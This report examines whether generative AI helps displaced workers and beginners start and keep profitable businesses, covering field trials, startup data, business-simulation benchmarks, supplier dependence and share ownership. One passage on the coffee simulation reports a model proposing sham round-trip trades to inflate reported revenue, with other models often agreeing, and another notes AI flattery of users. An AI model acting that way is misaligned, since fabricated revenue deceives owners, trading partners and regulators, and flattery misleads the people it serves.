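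A founder could rely on AI permanently for skills she lacks, but nobody assigns her tasks. She has to work out whether her problem is the price, the product or the location, and then decide what to do about it with limited money.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave a random half of them a WhatsApp contact that connected to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, prompted to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half got a training guide. Most of the owners farmed or sold food or clothing. They were 26 years old on average, and about 60% had been in business for less than two years.

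On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. Among owners whose businesses were in the better-performing half before the trial, those with the adviser did about 15% better than those without it. In the other half, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse.

The evidence for harm to weak performers is stronger than the evidence for benefit to strong performers. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the loss is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.02), but the gain isn't (p = 0.09).

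Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that everyone received generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, mixed with ideas that suited the particular business. Weak performers were more likely to follow the generic suggestions, while strong performers picked out the specific ones. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

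Advice to cut prices, for example, sounds sensible but can do a lot of damage. Suppose a stall owner buys drinks for 70 shillings each and sells them for 100, a profit of 30 per drink. If she cuts the price by 10%, to 90 shillings, her profit per drink falls to 20, and she must sell 50% more drinks to make the same total profit.

This explanation is less certain than the results. In a February 2024 version of the paper, the researchers suggested that weak performers did worse because they asked about harder problems, but they later dropped that idea. The trial also followed the businesses for only about two and a half months after owners got the adviser, so an owner who paid for advertising in September might not have seen new customers by early November.

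Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the split. Otis and colleagues found no measurable difference in the adviser's effect between owners who already used ChatGPT every week and those who didn't. (The appendix puts the weekly users at 36%, while the magazine article says 80% of participants had never used any generative AI, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

However, poor performance isn't the same as inexperience. Most of the strong performers were fairly new to business too, but their businesses were already doing well, which is some sign of good judgment. All of the participants also had a business to apply the advice to, unlike someone who has just been laid off and is wondering whether to start one.

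### Trials with newer models

The largest gains so far come from a trial with 515 high-growth startups. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, report that the treated startups had 1.9 times as much revenue as the others and were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for workers was unchanged. (Koning worked on the Kenyan trial as well.)

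*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment in which every startup received advanced AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. The treated group also saw case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the control group attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The treated startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, especially in strategy and product development. One of them automated bid preparation without hiring any technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 in the ten-week program.

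The trial measured the value of knowing where to use AI. This is good news for founders who can get that knowledge, since case studies cost little to share. But it suggests that an AI subscription alone is worth much less than the headline figure.

The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the most successful treated startups earned far more than the most successful control startups. A few startups like these can raise the average even if most gain nothing. For example, suppose each group has ten startups, nine of which earn $1,000. If the tenth earns $11,000 in the control group and $29,000 in the treated group, total revenue is $20,000 in the control group and $38,000 in the treated group, which is 1.9 times as high.

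This resembles the Kenyan pattern, but the Kenyan researchers knew who had been doing well before the trial, whereas the 90th percentile describes who did well by the end, so some of the most successful startups may have looked ordinary at the start. Unlike in Kenya, AI-related help clearly raised average performance. However, startups that aim to grow fast are an unusual group, and the trial did not test whether AI helps a struggling shop recover.

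*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial from November 2026 with complete beginners, who were school students at summer business camps in the United States. Some students practiced on six business problems with AI-simulated teammates that would not do the work for them. A teammate might suggest a flawed product, or state something false to test whether the student checked it. The other students worked through the same problems on worksheets and could use ordinary AI tools.

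Students who had practiced with the AI teammates scored 7.1 percentage points higher on their final business plans. The comparison covers only 52 students, and Google, which built the system, helped run the trial. The result also concerns only plans, and in the American GATE experiment, free training led more people to write business plans but didn't lead to more lasting businesses. Still, the design is promising because it trains people to reject bad suggestions, an ability that weak performers in Kenya seem to have lacked.

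Newer data on ordinary firms link AI use to higher earnings at new businesses, but they don't show whether AI helps inexperienced founders. A JPMorganChase Institute study of 124,000 small businesses found that regular AI users made about $47,000 more in their first year, while firms at least eight years old gained nothing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*). Some new firms have experienced founders, such as a plumber who opens a business after twenty years in the trade. Owners who pay for AI may also be more ambitious or have more customers to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

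Two studies that test this more directly have not yet reported results. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a trial of an AI mentor for business owners in Kampala, and Innovations for Poverty Action is evaluating a voice chatbot with 1,200 owners in Tanzania. The results should help show whether better models give weak performers better advice, or whether they still choose the wrong parts of it.

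### Cheaper experiments

*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, uses language models to read business handbooks, guides and case studies and score how much AI can help with the early work of starting a firm in each industry. It then checks the scores against a survey of 582 new American entrepreneurs.

After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose over 10% more in industries where AI could help more than in industries where it could help less. The new firms in those industries were also more likely to survive, and they grew faster and attracted more educated workers.

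The dissertation considers three explanations for the increase: AI could make experiments cheaper, capital could move toward these industries, or AI could fill gaps in founders' skills. The increase came mainly from industries where AI is useful and experimentation is especially important, which fits the first explanation. It found no evidence for the other two. The dissertation concludes that cheaper experiments mostly benefit high-ability entrepreneurs.

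It probably grew out of *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, a project by two Chicago doctoral students, Marchesi and Tang. They asked the same question with a similar method, and found more new firms but no change in the rate at which firms closed. They also found that workers in occupations suited to AI became more likely to move into self-employment.

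Cheaper experiments might favor able founders. Suppose each of an experienced founder's ideas has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100,000, as in the earlier prototype example, and each of a beginner's has a one-in-200 chance. The table shows the average gain per test.

| Cost of a test | Experienced founder | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Not worth testing | Not worth testing |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | Not worth testing |
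| $100 | $9,900 | $400 |

When a test costs $100, both founders enter, so a count of new founders would show that AI helps beginners start businesses. But nearly all of the gain goes to the experienced founder. The beginner would need 200 tests on average to find one good idea, and she may run out of time or money long before that.

This example could understate the beginner's odds. If AI also improved her ideas, so that one in 50 succeeded, her average gain at $100 a test would be $1,900. A lack of evidence that AI fills skill gaps doesn't show that it never does, and industry data are not well suited to detecting it. The conclusion about ability is also partly an inference from the quality of the new firms. Survival could have improved because abler people founded firms, or because AI helped mediocre founders avoid mistakes. Researchers would need to know more about each founder to distinguish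 between these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps beginners at least to start businesses. In the Chinese registration data, *AI as "Co-founder"* found that the new firms came from small and often first-time founders, with the strongest effects in industries that adopt AI rather than develop it. Lu and colleagues describe research by Cao and Bhatia which found that new ventures increased most among founders without management experience or advanced business degrees. They also describe a study by Heller and Asam of GitHub Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write code. Software startups more exposed to it got their first funding 19% faster, but the gains were larger for founders with more technical or managerial expertise.

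These results are reasonably consistent. AI seems to lead more beginners to start businesses, while experienced founders benefit more from it once they have started.

### Working alone or in a team

AI has made it much easier to launch a software product alone. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, by Hyunso Kim, Hyo Kang and Jaeyong Song, covers 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new digital products. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches.

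Solo founders made the largest gains in categories where teams used to be common, such as financial technology. This suggests that AI partly replaces a co-founder, for example by writing code for someone who can't program.

But teams' share of each day's ten highest-ranked products rose from 50% before ChatGPT's release to 53% afterward, even as their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. The increase was greatest for teams of five or more.

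That two-point fall seems too small to be consistent with the 90% figure. If teams had made 30% of launches in 2022, that difference in growth would have cut their share to about 19% by 2025. The fall is an average over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, so it may be small because the shift came late. Still, I trust the direction of these figures more than their size.

 

A ranking also can't show whether solo products got better or worse, because only ten products a day can be in the top ten. An average launch had a 12% chance of making the top ten in 2022, when there were about 80 launches a day, and a 9% chance in 2023, when there were about 113. A solo founder could have built a much better product with AI than she would have without it and still ranked lower.

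Most solo founders don't seem to stay with their products for long. The share of solo launches with an update on the site within a year fell from 4.9% to 3%. But if solo launches doubled, the number with an update would still rise, from 49 out of 1,000 to 60 out of 2,000. A missing update also doesn't prove failure, since some founders may have improved their product without announcing it there.

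Kim, Kang and Song interpret the pattern as a result of experimentation becoming easier. This is consistent with the Chicago dissertation, even though the dissertation's new firms survived longer and these launches were abandoned more often. Someone can post a product in an afternoon without starting a firm, and easier testing should produce many abandoned products as well as a few stronger businesses.

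### Experience became more valuable before ChatGPT

An earlier wave of AI also seems to have favored experienced specialists. In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2025) used the LinkedIn histories of about 950,000 Americans from 2007 to 2019 to compare industries with high and low AI exposure before and after 2012. Companies began to take the technology seriously after a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in an image-recognition competition late that year.

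People in exposed industries became 0.13 percentage points more likely to be founders, compared with a normal rate of 2.3%. The increase was proportionally larger for people who had worked in research, a category that includes engineers and software developers. Before 2012, the researchers most likely to start a company in exposed industries had less than ten years of research experience. Afterward, researchers with 10 to 15 years of experience became more likely to start one, and junior researchers became relatively less likely. There was no such shift in less exposed industries.

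Yan and Zhou suggest that AI made judgment and industry knowledge more valuable by taking over routine analysis. That may be true, but founding rates in the exposed industries were already rising faster before 2012, so AI may not explain all of the increase in founders.

The finding also may not carry over to language models. In 2015, building a product with a neural network took a lot of data and people who knew how to train it, which favored specialists. Today anyone can give a chatbot instructions in plain English. That removes one advantage of technical experience, but founders who know what customers in an industry need still have an advantage.

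### Overconfidence and learning

A beginner may not notice when AI gives bad advice, because the advice usually sounds confident and well organized. In one experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, people accepted more than half of the AI's incorrect solutions. In another study, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

Flattery is a particular danger for founders, who often ask leading questions. A laid-off clerk who asks a chatbot why small insurers will want to hire her may get five good reasons, but if she asks why they might not, she could learn that most have already bought claims software. For this reason, Lu and colleagues recommend asking open or critical questions. They also warn that AI can make a business look ready before it is. A founder can have a polished website and persuasive product descriptions before she has found a supplier.

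Relying too much on AI may also slow learning. Learners with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice sessions, but once they lost access to it, they did 17% worse than learners who had never had it. In another experiment, programmers who used AI while learning a new coding tool understood the tool less well than those who didn't use AI. Among the AI users, those who asked it to explain ideas learned more than those who had it do the work.

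Across 13 studies, people thought workers who used AI deserved less pay because they seemed to have put in less effort. A new freelancer with no reputation might find this judgment harder to overcome than a consultant whose clients already trust her.

Much of this evidence comes from students and employees rather than founders, as Lu and colleagues note. Founders also get feedback that students don't, because customers who don't buy will eventually correct their overconfidence. But by then, a displaced worker may have already spent her severance pay.

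### A claims manager and a recent graduate

Suppose a 45-year-old claims manager and a 23-year-old graduate both ask an AI how to win work from small insurers. It suggests two ideas to both, charging less than competitors and offering a service that catches duplicate repair bills. The manager has seen how much duplicate bills cost and knows who at an insurer would pay to stop them. The graduate can't easily tell which idea is better, and charging less is simpler.

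AI should therefore make the manager's knowledge more useful, because it can build the billing tool she couldn't have programmed herself. This is probably the best case for turning a displaced worker into an owner. Founders of high-growth companies are about 45 on average, according to research that Yan and Zhou cite, so she wouldn't be unusually old to start.

Her advantage has limits, though. She knows claims, but she may know nothing about setting prices or finding customers, and generic advice on either could mislead her as easily as anyone else. The Kenyan owners who gained had already shown they could run a business. In Canada, laid-off workers who had ranked high at their old employer did no better as founders. If insurers begin settling claims completely differently, some of her knowledge will be out of date.

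The graduate can make up for some of her inexperience with time. If she lives cheaply with her parents, she can keep experimenting through more failures than someone with a mortgage could, and she will learn something about customers from each one. She would probably learn more by using AI to challenge her plans, as the students at the business camps did, than by asking it to write them.

She might also do better with a partner. The graduate could build and test software with AI while the manager decided what it should do and introduced her to insurers. Product Hunt's rankings suggest that teams like this still do better than people working alone. But graduates usually meet experienced people like the manager at work, so a graduate who can't get an entry-level job also loses the chance to find such a partner.

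## Who keeps the income when every business can use the same AI models?

If a laid-off claims manager can build a billing tool with AI, her former colleagues and the insurers she hopes to sell it to can build one too. They all have access to the same models at about the same price. The money AI saves her may therefore end up with her customers or with the company that supplies the model.

### Competition from other founders

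The worker in the earlier example could run a business with $52,000 in annual revenue and, with AI, $5,000 in overhead. That would leave her $47,000, slightly more than the $45,000 job she could get after her layoff. But low overhead attracts other founders too. If they push prices down by 15%, her revenue falls to $44,200 and her income to $39,200, and the job becomes the better choice.

Lower prices may also bring in more customers, so the result depends on how strongly demand responds.

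| After a 15% price cut, she sells | Revenue | Income | Compared with the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% less | $42,432 | $37,432 | −$7,568 |
| The same amount | $44,200 | $39,200 | −$5,800 |
| 10% more | $48,620 | $43,620 | −$1,380 |
| 20% more | $53,040 | $48,040 | +$3,040 |

If her overhead stays the same, she has to sell about 13% more to match the job's pay, and about 18% more to earn what she did before the new competitors arrived.

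Lower prices probably wouldn't increase demand for claims processing much, because the number of claims depends on accidents and storms. They seem more likely to increase demand for custom software. A dentist who would never pay $20,000 for a booking system might pay $1,000.

Even where demand grows, she has to share it with other sellers. If customers buy 20% more in total but the number of sellers grows by 25%, each seller gets 4% less work (1.20 / 1.25 = 0.96), and she earns $37,432.

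More sales can also mean more work. Suppose she worked 2,000 hours a year before the price cut and needs 2,400 to sell 20% more. Her income rises to $48,040, but she now makes about $20 an hour instead of $23.50. A $45,000 job with 2,000 hours a year pays $22.50 an hour. She earns more per hour than she would in that job only if AI does most of the extra work.

The income she loses becomes savings for her customers, who in claims processing are insurers. Those savings go to the insurers' shareholders or, if insurers also compete hard on price, to policyholders.

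### What AI leaves people to sell

Easier entry has lowered pay before. Autor and Thompson studied 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018 and scored each by how much specialized knowledge its tasks required. When an occupation's score rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%, and when the score fell, wages fell in proportion. Employment moved in the opposite direction from wages, as it did for the accounting and inventory clerks. The data cover occupations rather than businesses, but a freelancer can't charge much more than an employer would pay someone to do the same work.

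So a claims clerk is better off if AI takes over her paperwork than if AI settles disputed claims. Autor and Thompson expect coding tools to raise the pay of senior engineers, who can leave routine code to the tools and concentrate on design. Junior engineers were hired to write that routine code, so their wages would fall, although more people might enter the field.

Medicine could be a more hopeful case. If AI diagnoses patients well, nurse practitioners could take on work that only doctors do now, provided the licensing rules allow it. Some might open their own clinics in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists. This is probably the best argument that AI could spread business ownership, because AI would let people sell a service they couldn't offer before. But a nurse practitioner who opens a clinic hasn't been displaced, and the doctors she competes with may earn less.

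Practical know-how may also be less secure than it used to be. Older software needed a programmer to spell out every rule, which protected people whose skills were hard to put into words. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up some of those skills without anyone explaining them. The payroll data don't yet show experienced workers doing worse in occupations exposed to AI, but a claims manager starting a business needs her experience to stay valuable for years.

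People who work with AI may have only a temporary advantage. In chess, teams of a human and a computer briefly beat both humans and computers playing alone, until computers improved so much that the human partner no longer helped. A founder who sells AI-assisted claims work relies on the same kind of team. If she spends $6,000 to get started and earns $2,000 a year more than she would in a job, she needs three years to recover her money. AI companies release better models every few months, so her advantage could disappear before then.

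Autor and Thompson describe two futures, and founders would do much better in the one where new kinds of expertise keep appearing, because people who learn a new skill early can sell it before many others have it. Past examples of new expertise include web design, which US statistical agencies began to recognize as an occupation in the 1990s, and data science, which they began to recognize in 2018.

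In the other future, human labor is no longer scarce, but beachfront property, exclusive experiences and social status still are. A business could then earn more than a normal return only if it owned something scarce, and few displaced workers own beachfront property.

Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. Their forecast offers some comfort to a founder who needs five good years, but not to a 30-year-old who needs an income until retirement.

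### Can AI run the business too?

So far, the founder has still made the decisions herself. In 2026, several research groups tested whether AI could make them too.

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), AI agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days. Each agent began with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large clients. It had to infer from sales records and social media posts how satisfied customers were and what they would pay.

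Only three of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, finished any run with more money than they started with, and each of them also went bankrupt at least once in three attempts. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, while a simple program with fixed prices and no language model ended with $15.8 million.

That comparison slightly favors the simple program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it in the simulation and reported the best. They also estimate that a near-perfect strategy could earn about $2.2 billion, though they call the estimate loose. Neither the program's result nor this estimate shows how a human founder would have done.

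Newer models look much better. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade with two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model started with $7,000 and ran one roaster for 90 days, while other AI agents ran the other five firms and bargained with it.

| Who ran the roaster | Average net income | Fees for using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $42 |
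| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $156 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $60 |
| Simple rule-based program | $3,163 | None |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $2 |

The two leaders made four to five times as much as the rule-based program, mainly by charging higher prices. Sonnet 5.5 also bought its beans far more cheaply. The two simulations are too different to measure progress precisely, but the losses of mid-2026 models to a simple program don't show that AI can't run a business.

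The roasters' high profits also depended on a rule of the game that nobody could open a third roaster. In a real market, people who saw a business make $15,925 in three months on $7,000 of capital and $42 of AI would want to start one.

Real shops run by AI have had mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic let a modified version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, later opened stores and cafés run by AI agents. A year after the first vending machine, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

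Petersson has an obvious interest in saying so. Opening a shop and hiring staff are much easier than making a profit. At Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, an agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Early on, it ordered too many candles (Bloomberg Government, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026), and the shop's first takings were only about $2,000.

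Someone also has to answer for what an agent does. When Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could report more revenue. Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. An owner who could face fraud charges for trades like these would want to check the books, so human owners may still have work even if AI makes most of the decisions.

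But a responsible owner doesn't have to be a displaced worker. The insurance clerk's hypothetical firm with four employees made $150,000 a year before she paid herself. Hiring a manager to replace her would have cost $80,000 of that. If an AI manager cost almost nothing, she could stop working and keep nearly all of the $150,000. Her competitors could do the same, though, and if they cut prices, she could eventually lose up to $80,000 of it. How much she keeps after that depends on whether she has something they can't copy, such as a good location or loyal customers.

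If AI managed businesses well, investors could also start them without finding a founder. The advantage would then shift from people who know how to run a claims business toward people with the money to open ten of them.

### Depending on a supplier

Founders who build products on AI usually rent the model from another company. Bena and colleagues classified US startups whose products depend on generative AI by how much each relied on outside models.

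| Reliance on outside AI models | Share of AI-native startups |
|---|---|
| High | 43.8% |
| Medium, combined with the startup's own technology or data | 51.0% |
| Low | 5.2% |

Only 1.3% of these companies built their own core models or infrastructure. A language model classified the companies from websites and other public material, so the line between high and medium reliance is rough. Still, hardly any of them could operate as usual without a supplier.

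Bena and colleagues separately looked at startups that use AI internally. OpenAI's products made up 49% of the tools these startups named, and Anthropic's made up 22%. Another 23% were GitHub Copilot and Cursor, coding tools that also offer both companies' models.

A freelancer who uses ChatGPT to draft letters is in a safer position than AI-native startups, because she can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon. If she instead sells a product that sends every customer's documents to a particular model, she has to test a replacement before switching, and some customers may notice the difference.

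A model supplier can take some of a founder's income by charging more. Suppose her claims software brings in $60,000 a year and she pays $12,000 in model fees. If the fees double, she has $36,000 left instead of $48,000. Competitors who use the same model face the same increase, so they may all raise prices and pass part of it on to customers. But if the supplier sells claims software too, it pays only its own computing costs and can keep its price low.

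The leading companies have raised some prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost twice as much per use as an earlier GPT model, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. OpenAI also switched Codex, its coding tool, from charging by the message to charging by the amount of text processed, which costs heavy users more. A founder who is happy with an older model can avoid the GPT-5.5 increase for as long as OpenAI keeps selling that model.

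Suppliers can also cut off access. Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, reported in June 2025 that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before withdrawing nearly all of its direct capacity for several Claude models. Windsurf removed those models from its free plan and offered a discount on a Google model instead, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and he also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). By mid-July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

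A similar dispute followed in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that Cursor would lose access to its models on November 12 and would not get the upcoming Astra model. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. The market research firm IDC noted in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision also strengthened Codex, OpenAI's competitor to Cursor.

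OpenAI then reversed its decision. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported on December 3 that a new deal would keep OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build.

These cases show that suppliers will use their power, but a one-person business is in less danger than they suggest. Windsurf and Cursor got into trouble because a rival was buying them, or was reportedly about to. OpenAI is unlikely to care who owns a former claims clerk's software. But she would have less protection if a supplier did cut her off. Cursor had a custom contract that gave it about eleven weeks' notice, while a tiny customer normally has to accept standard terms. European law wouldn't help her much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's switching rules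 protect customers who leave a provider, but not those a provider drops.

A small business is more likely to lose access to AI models because of a decision unrelated to the business. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models. Anthropic responded by suspending the models for all users, which frustrated customers in the technology sector, according to *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

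Ordinary product changes can do similar damage. Zapier, a service that links programs, retired its connection to an OpenAI feature called Assistants. Small businesses that relied on the connection had their automated tasks stop working, according to Kilo, a software vendor that promotes open-source alternatives. Many of the owners probably didn't think of themselves as OpenAI's customers.

### Rival suppliers and open models

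Founders have some protection as long as suppliers compete, because a supplier that mistreats its customers gives its rivals a chance to win them over. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement about Cursor, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity to support Claude there, Euronext reported.

Competition over price is harder to judge. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out within two days of each other in September 2026, both cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Close competitors often charge the same price because either would lose customers by charging more. But two companies could also match prices to avoid a price war.

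The second protection comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. A developer can't take those files back, and any company with suitable computers can offer the model for rent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report on the large AI models that others build products on, warned that if a few companies owned the models and data, everyone else could lose income and opportunities. It said open-source projects could counteract this, but expected open models to stay far behind private ones because training takes so much data and computing power.

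On some work, open-weight models now perform almost as well as the best proprietary ones. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests AI agents on 122 professional tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them, and the open-weight Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 43.4%, a difference of three tasks. A founder who needs help with well-defined jobs may find an open model nearly as good.

In the coffee simulation, however, Kimi made less than a quarter of what Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, and its fees were higher. So open models protect a founder against losing access but may not save her money. A competitor with a better model could also still outbargain her.

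Cheap AI can also perform well. In that simulation, Sonnet 5.5 cost about a quarter as much to run as Claude Opus 5.5 and earned nearly three times as much. If prices for a given quality of work keep falling, AI suppliers will find it harder to take a large share of founders' income. But falling prices also help a founder's competitors. If her overhead drops from $5,000 to $2,000, she keeps the extra $3,000 only until other founders cut their prices.

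### Who owns the expensive part

The most expensive machinery in this economy is in data centers. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes energy, equipment, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. If all 7.4 million US workers displaced in 2023–2025 had pooled $20,000 each, they would have raised about $148 billion, or 5% of that amount.

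Founders can rent data centers much as truck drivers used public roads, but governments let every trucker use the roads on the same terms. Private companies own the data centers, and several also sell software and services that compete with their customers' products.

Shareholders may not make much money from the building boom. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. If the companies build too much capacity, they may have to rent it out cheaply, which would benefit founders and their customers at shareholders' expense.

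Anthropic and OpenAI currently collect 89% of AI startups' revenue, according to a headline in The Information. That figure is revenue before expenses, and both companies have enormous computing bills. It also leaves out the income of ordinary businesses that use AI, such as a freelance bookkeeper who handles twice as many clients with it. But it suggests that startups building on these models bring in far less revenue than the two companies that supply most of them.

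### Work that needs a person

Founders may be better protected in trades that AI can't easily do, such as plumbing. In Bena and colleagues' data, over half of US industries had almost no exposure to generative AI, and exposure was low where work is manual or involves dealing with people in person.

However, physical work doesn't necessarily make the worker an owner. When one of Andon Labs' cafés needed a barista, the AI agent in charge advertised the job. The barista was an employee, and any profits would go to whoever owned the café.

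Displaced office workers may also crowd into these trades. If thousands of former clerks start cleaning businesses, which take little money or training to set up, cleaners' prices will fall much as prices for claims processing did in the example. Electricians are safer from this competition because a license takes years to get, but a laid-off clerk with a mortgage may not be able to wait that long.

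Trust protects an owner's income in a similar way. Three small insurers that have worked with a claims manager for ten years may keep paying her even if a stranger with the same AI offers to do the work for 15% less. They know she will answer the phone when a claim goes wrong. A recent graduate doesn't yet have clients who trust her like this.

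## Could displaced workers own AI capital through shares or public funds?

A laid-off clerk could also become an owner by buying shares. If companies become more profitable by replacing workers like her with AI, a large enough portfolio would pay her part of the savings, but most workers own far too little stock for that.

### How much she would need

At a 4% return, the clerk would need $1.5 million to replace her $60,000 salary. If she had saved a tenth of that salary every year and earned 5% after inflation, she would have reached that sum after about 53 years.

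Most displaced workers find another job, so that target may be too high. If her best new job pays $45,000, she needs to replace only $15,000 a year. She would still need $375,000 in capital ($15,000 ÷ 0.04).

AI shares could also work as insurance, because they should do well if AI takes her job. Suppose she owns $50,000 of shares and their value doubles around the time of her layoff. She gains $50,000, or ten months of her old pay. If she takes the $45,000 job and works for another 20 years, she loses $300,000 in wages, and her shares would have to reach seven times their original value to cover that loss.

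This insurance also fails in some of the futures where she needs it. If AI disappoints investors, share prices could crash and her employer might lay her off in the recession that followed. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value after that boom ended in 2000. And if AI works well but competition passes its benefits to customers through lower prices, she could lose her job without her shares rising much.

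### Who owns shares now

Federal Reserve estimates for the second quarter of 2026 show how unevenly American households own stocks and mutual funds outside their retirement accounts. *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the figures for the richest 1% and the poorest half, and *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) gives those for the groups in between.

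| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50.9% |
| Next 9% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 11% |
| Poorest half | 0.6% |

The richest 1% held nearly $33 trillion, which works out at roughly $25 million per household. The poorest half averaged less than $6,000.

The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, a data series last updated in June, put the poorest half's share at 1.1% in the first quarter. Both this figure and the one from three months earlier are tiny, and the drop of almost half between them more likely reflects revised estimates than a real decline.

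Counting the stock in retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share from 88% to about 82%, by Liverance's calculation.

In the survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), about 56% of families owned some stock, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). Only 19% owned shares in individual companies. Half of those direct owners held $30,000 or less, while the average was $524,300 because a few portfolios were very large.

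Retirement accounts are the main way workers own capital. About 55% of families have one, with a median balance of $106,000 (Revell, 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*). At 4%, that balance yields $4,240 a year, less than one month of the clerk's old salary. In the 2022 survey, families in the poorer half who owned any stock held a median of $12,600 in stock (Beren, 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*).

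About 70% of families aged 45 to 64 have some kind of retirement plan, compared with 65.1% of all working-age families (Beren, 2026, *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%*). A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has usually had no chance to build up a retirement plan.

With holdings this unequal, even a large rise in the market does little for most households. Between March and June 2026, the value of the stock that American households own directly grew by about $8.1 trillion, according to figures in *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time* (Ehsan, 2026). If that growth was divided according to the shares in the table, the average household gained about $700 in the poorer half and about $3 million in the top 1%.

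### Selling at the wrong time

A layoff also stops the payroll deductions that buy a worker shares every month, and she may have to sell some of the shares she already owns to pay the rent.

In a Canadian study of mass layoffs, D'Astous and colleagues found that the share of people withdrawing money from their registered retirement savings rose by about 5 percentage points after a layoff.

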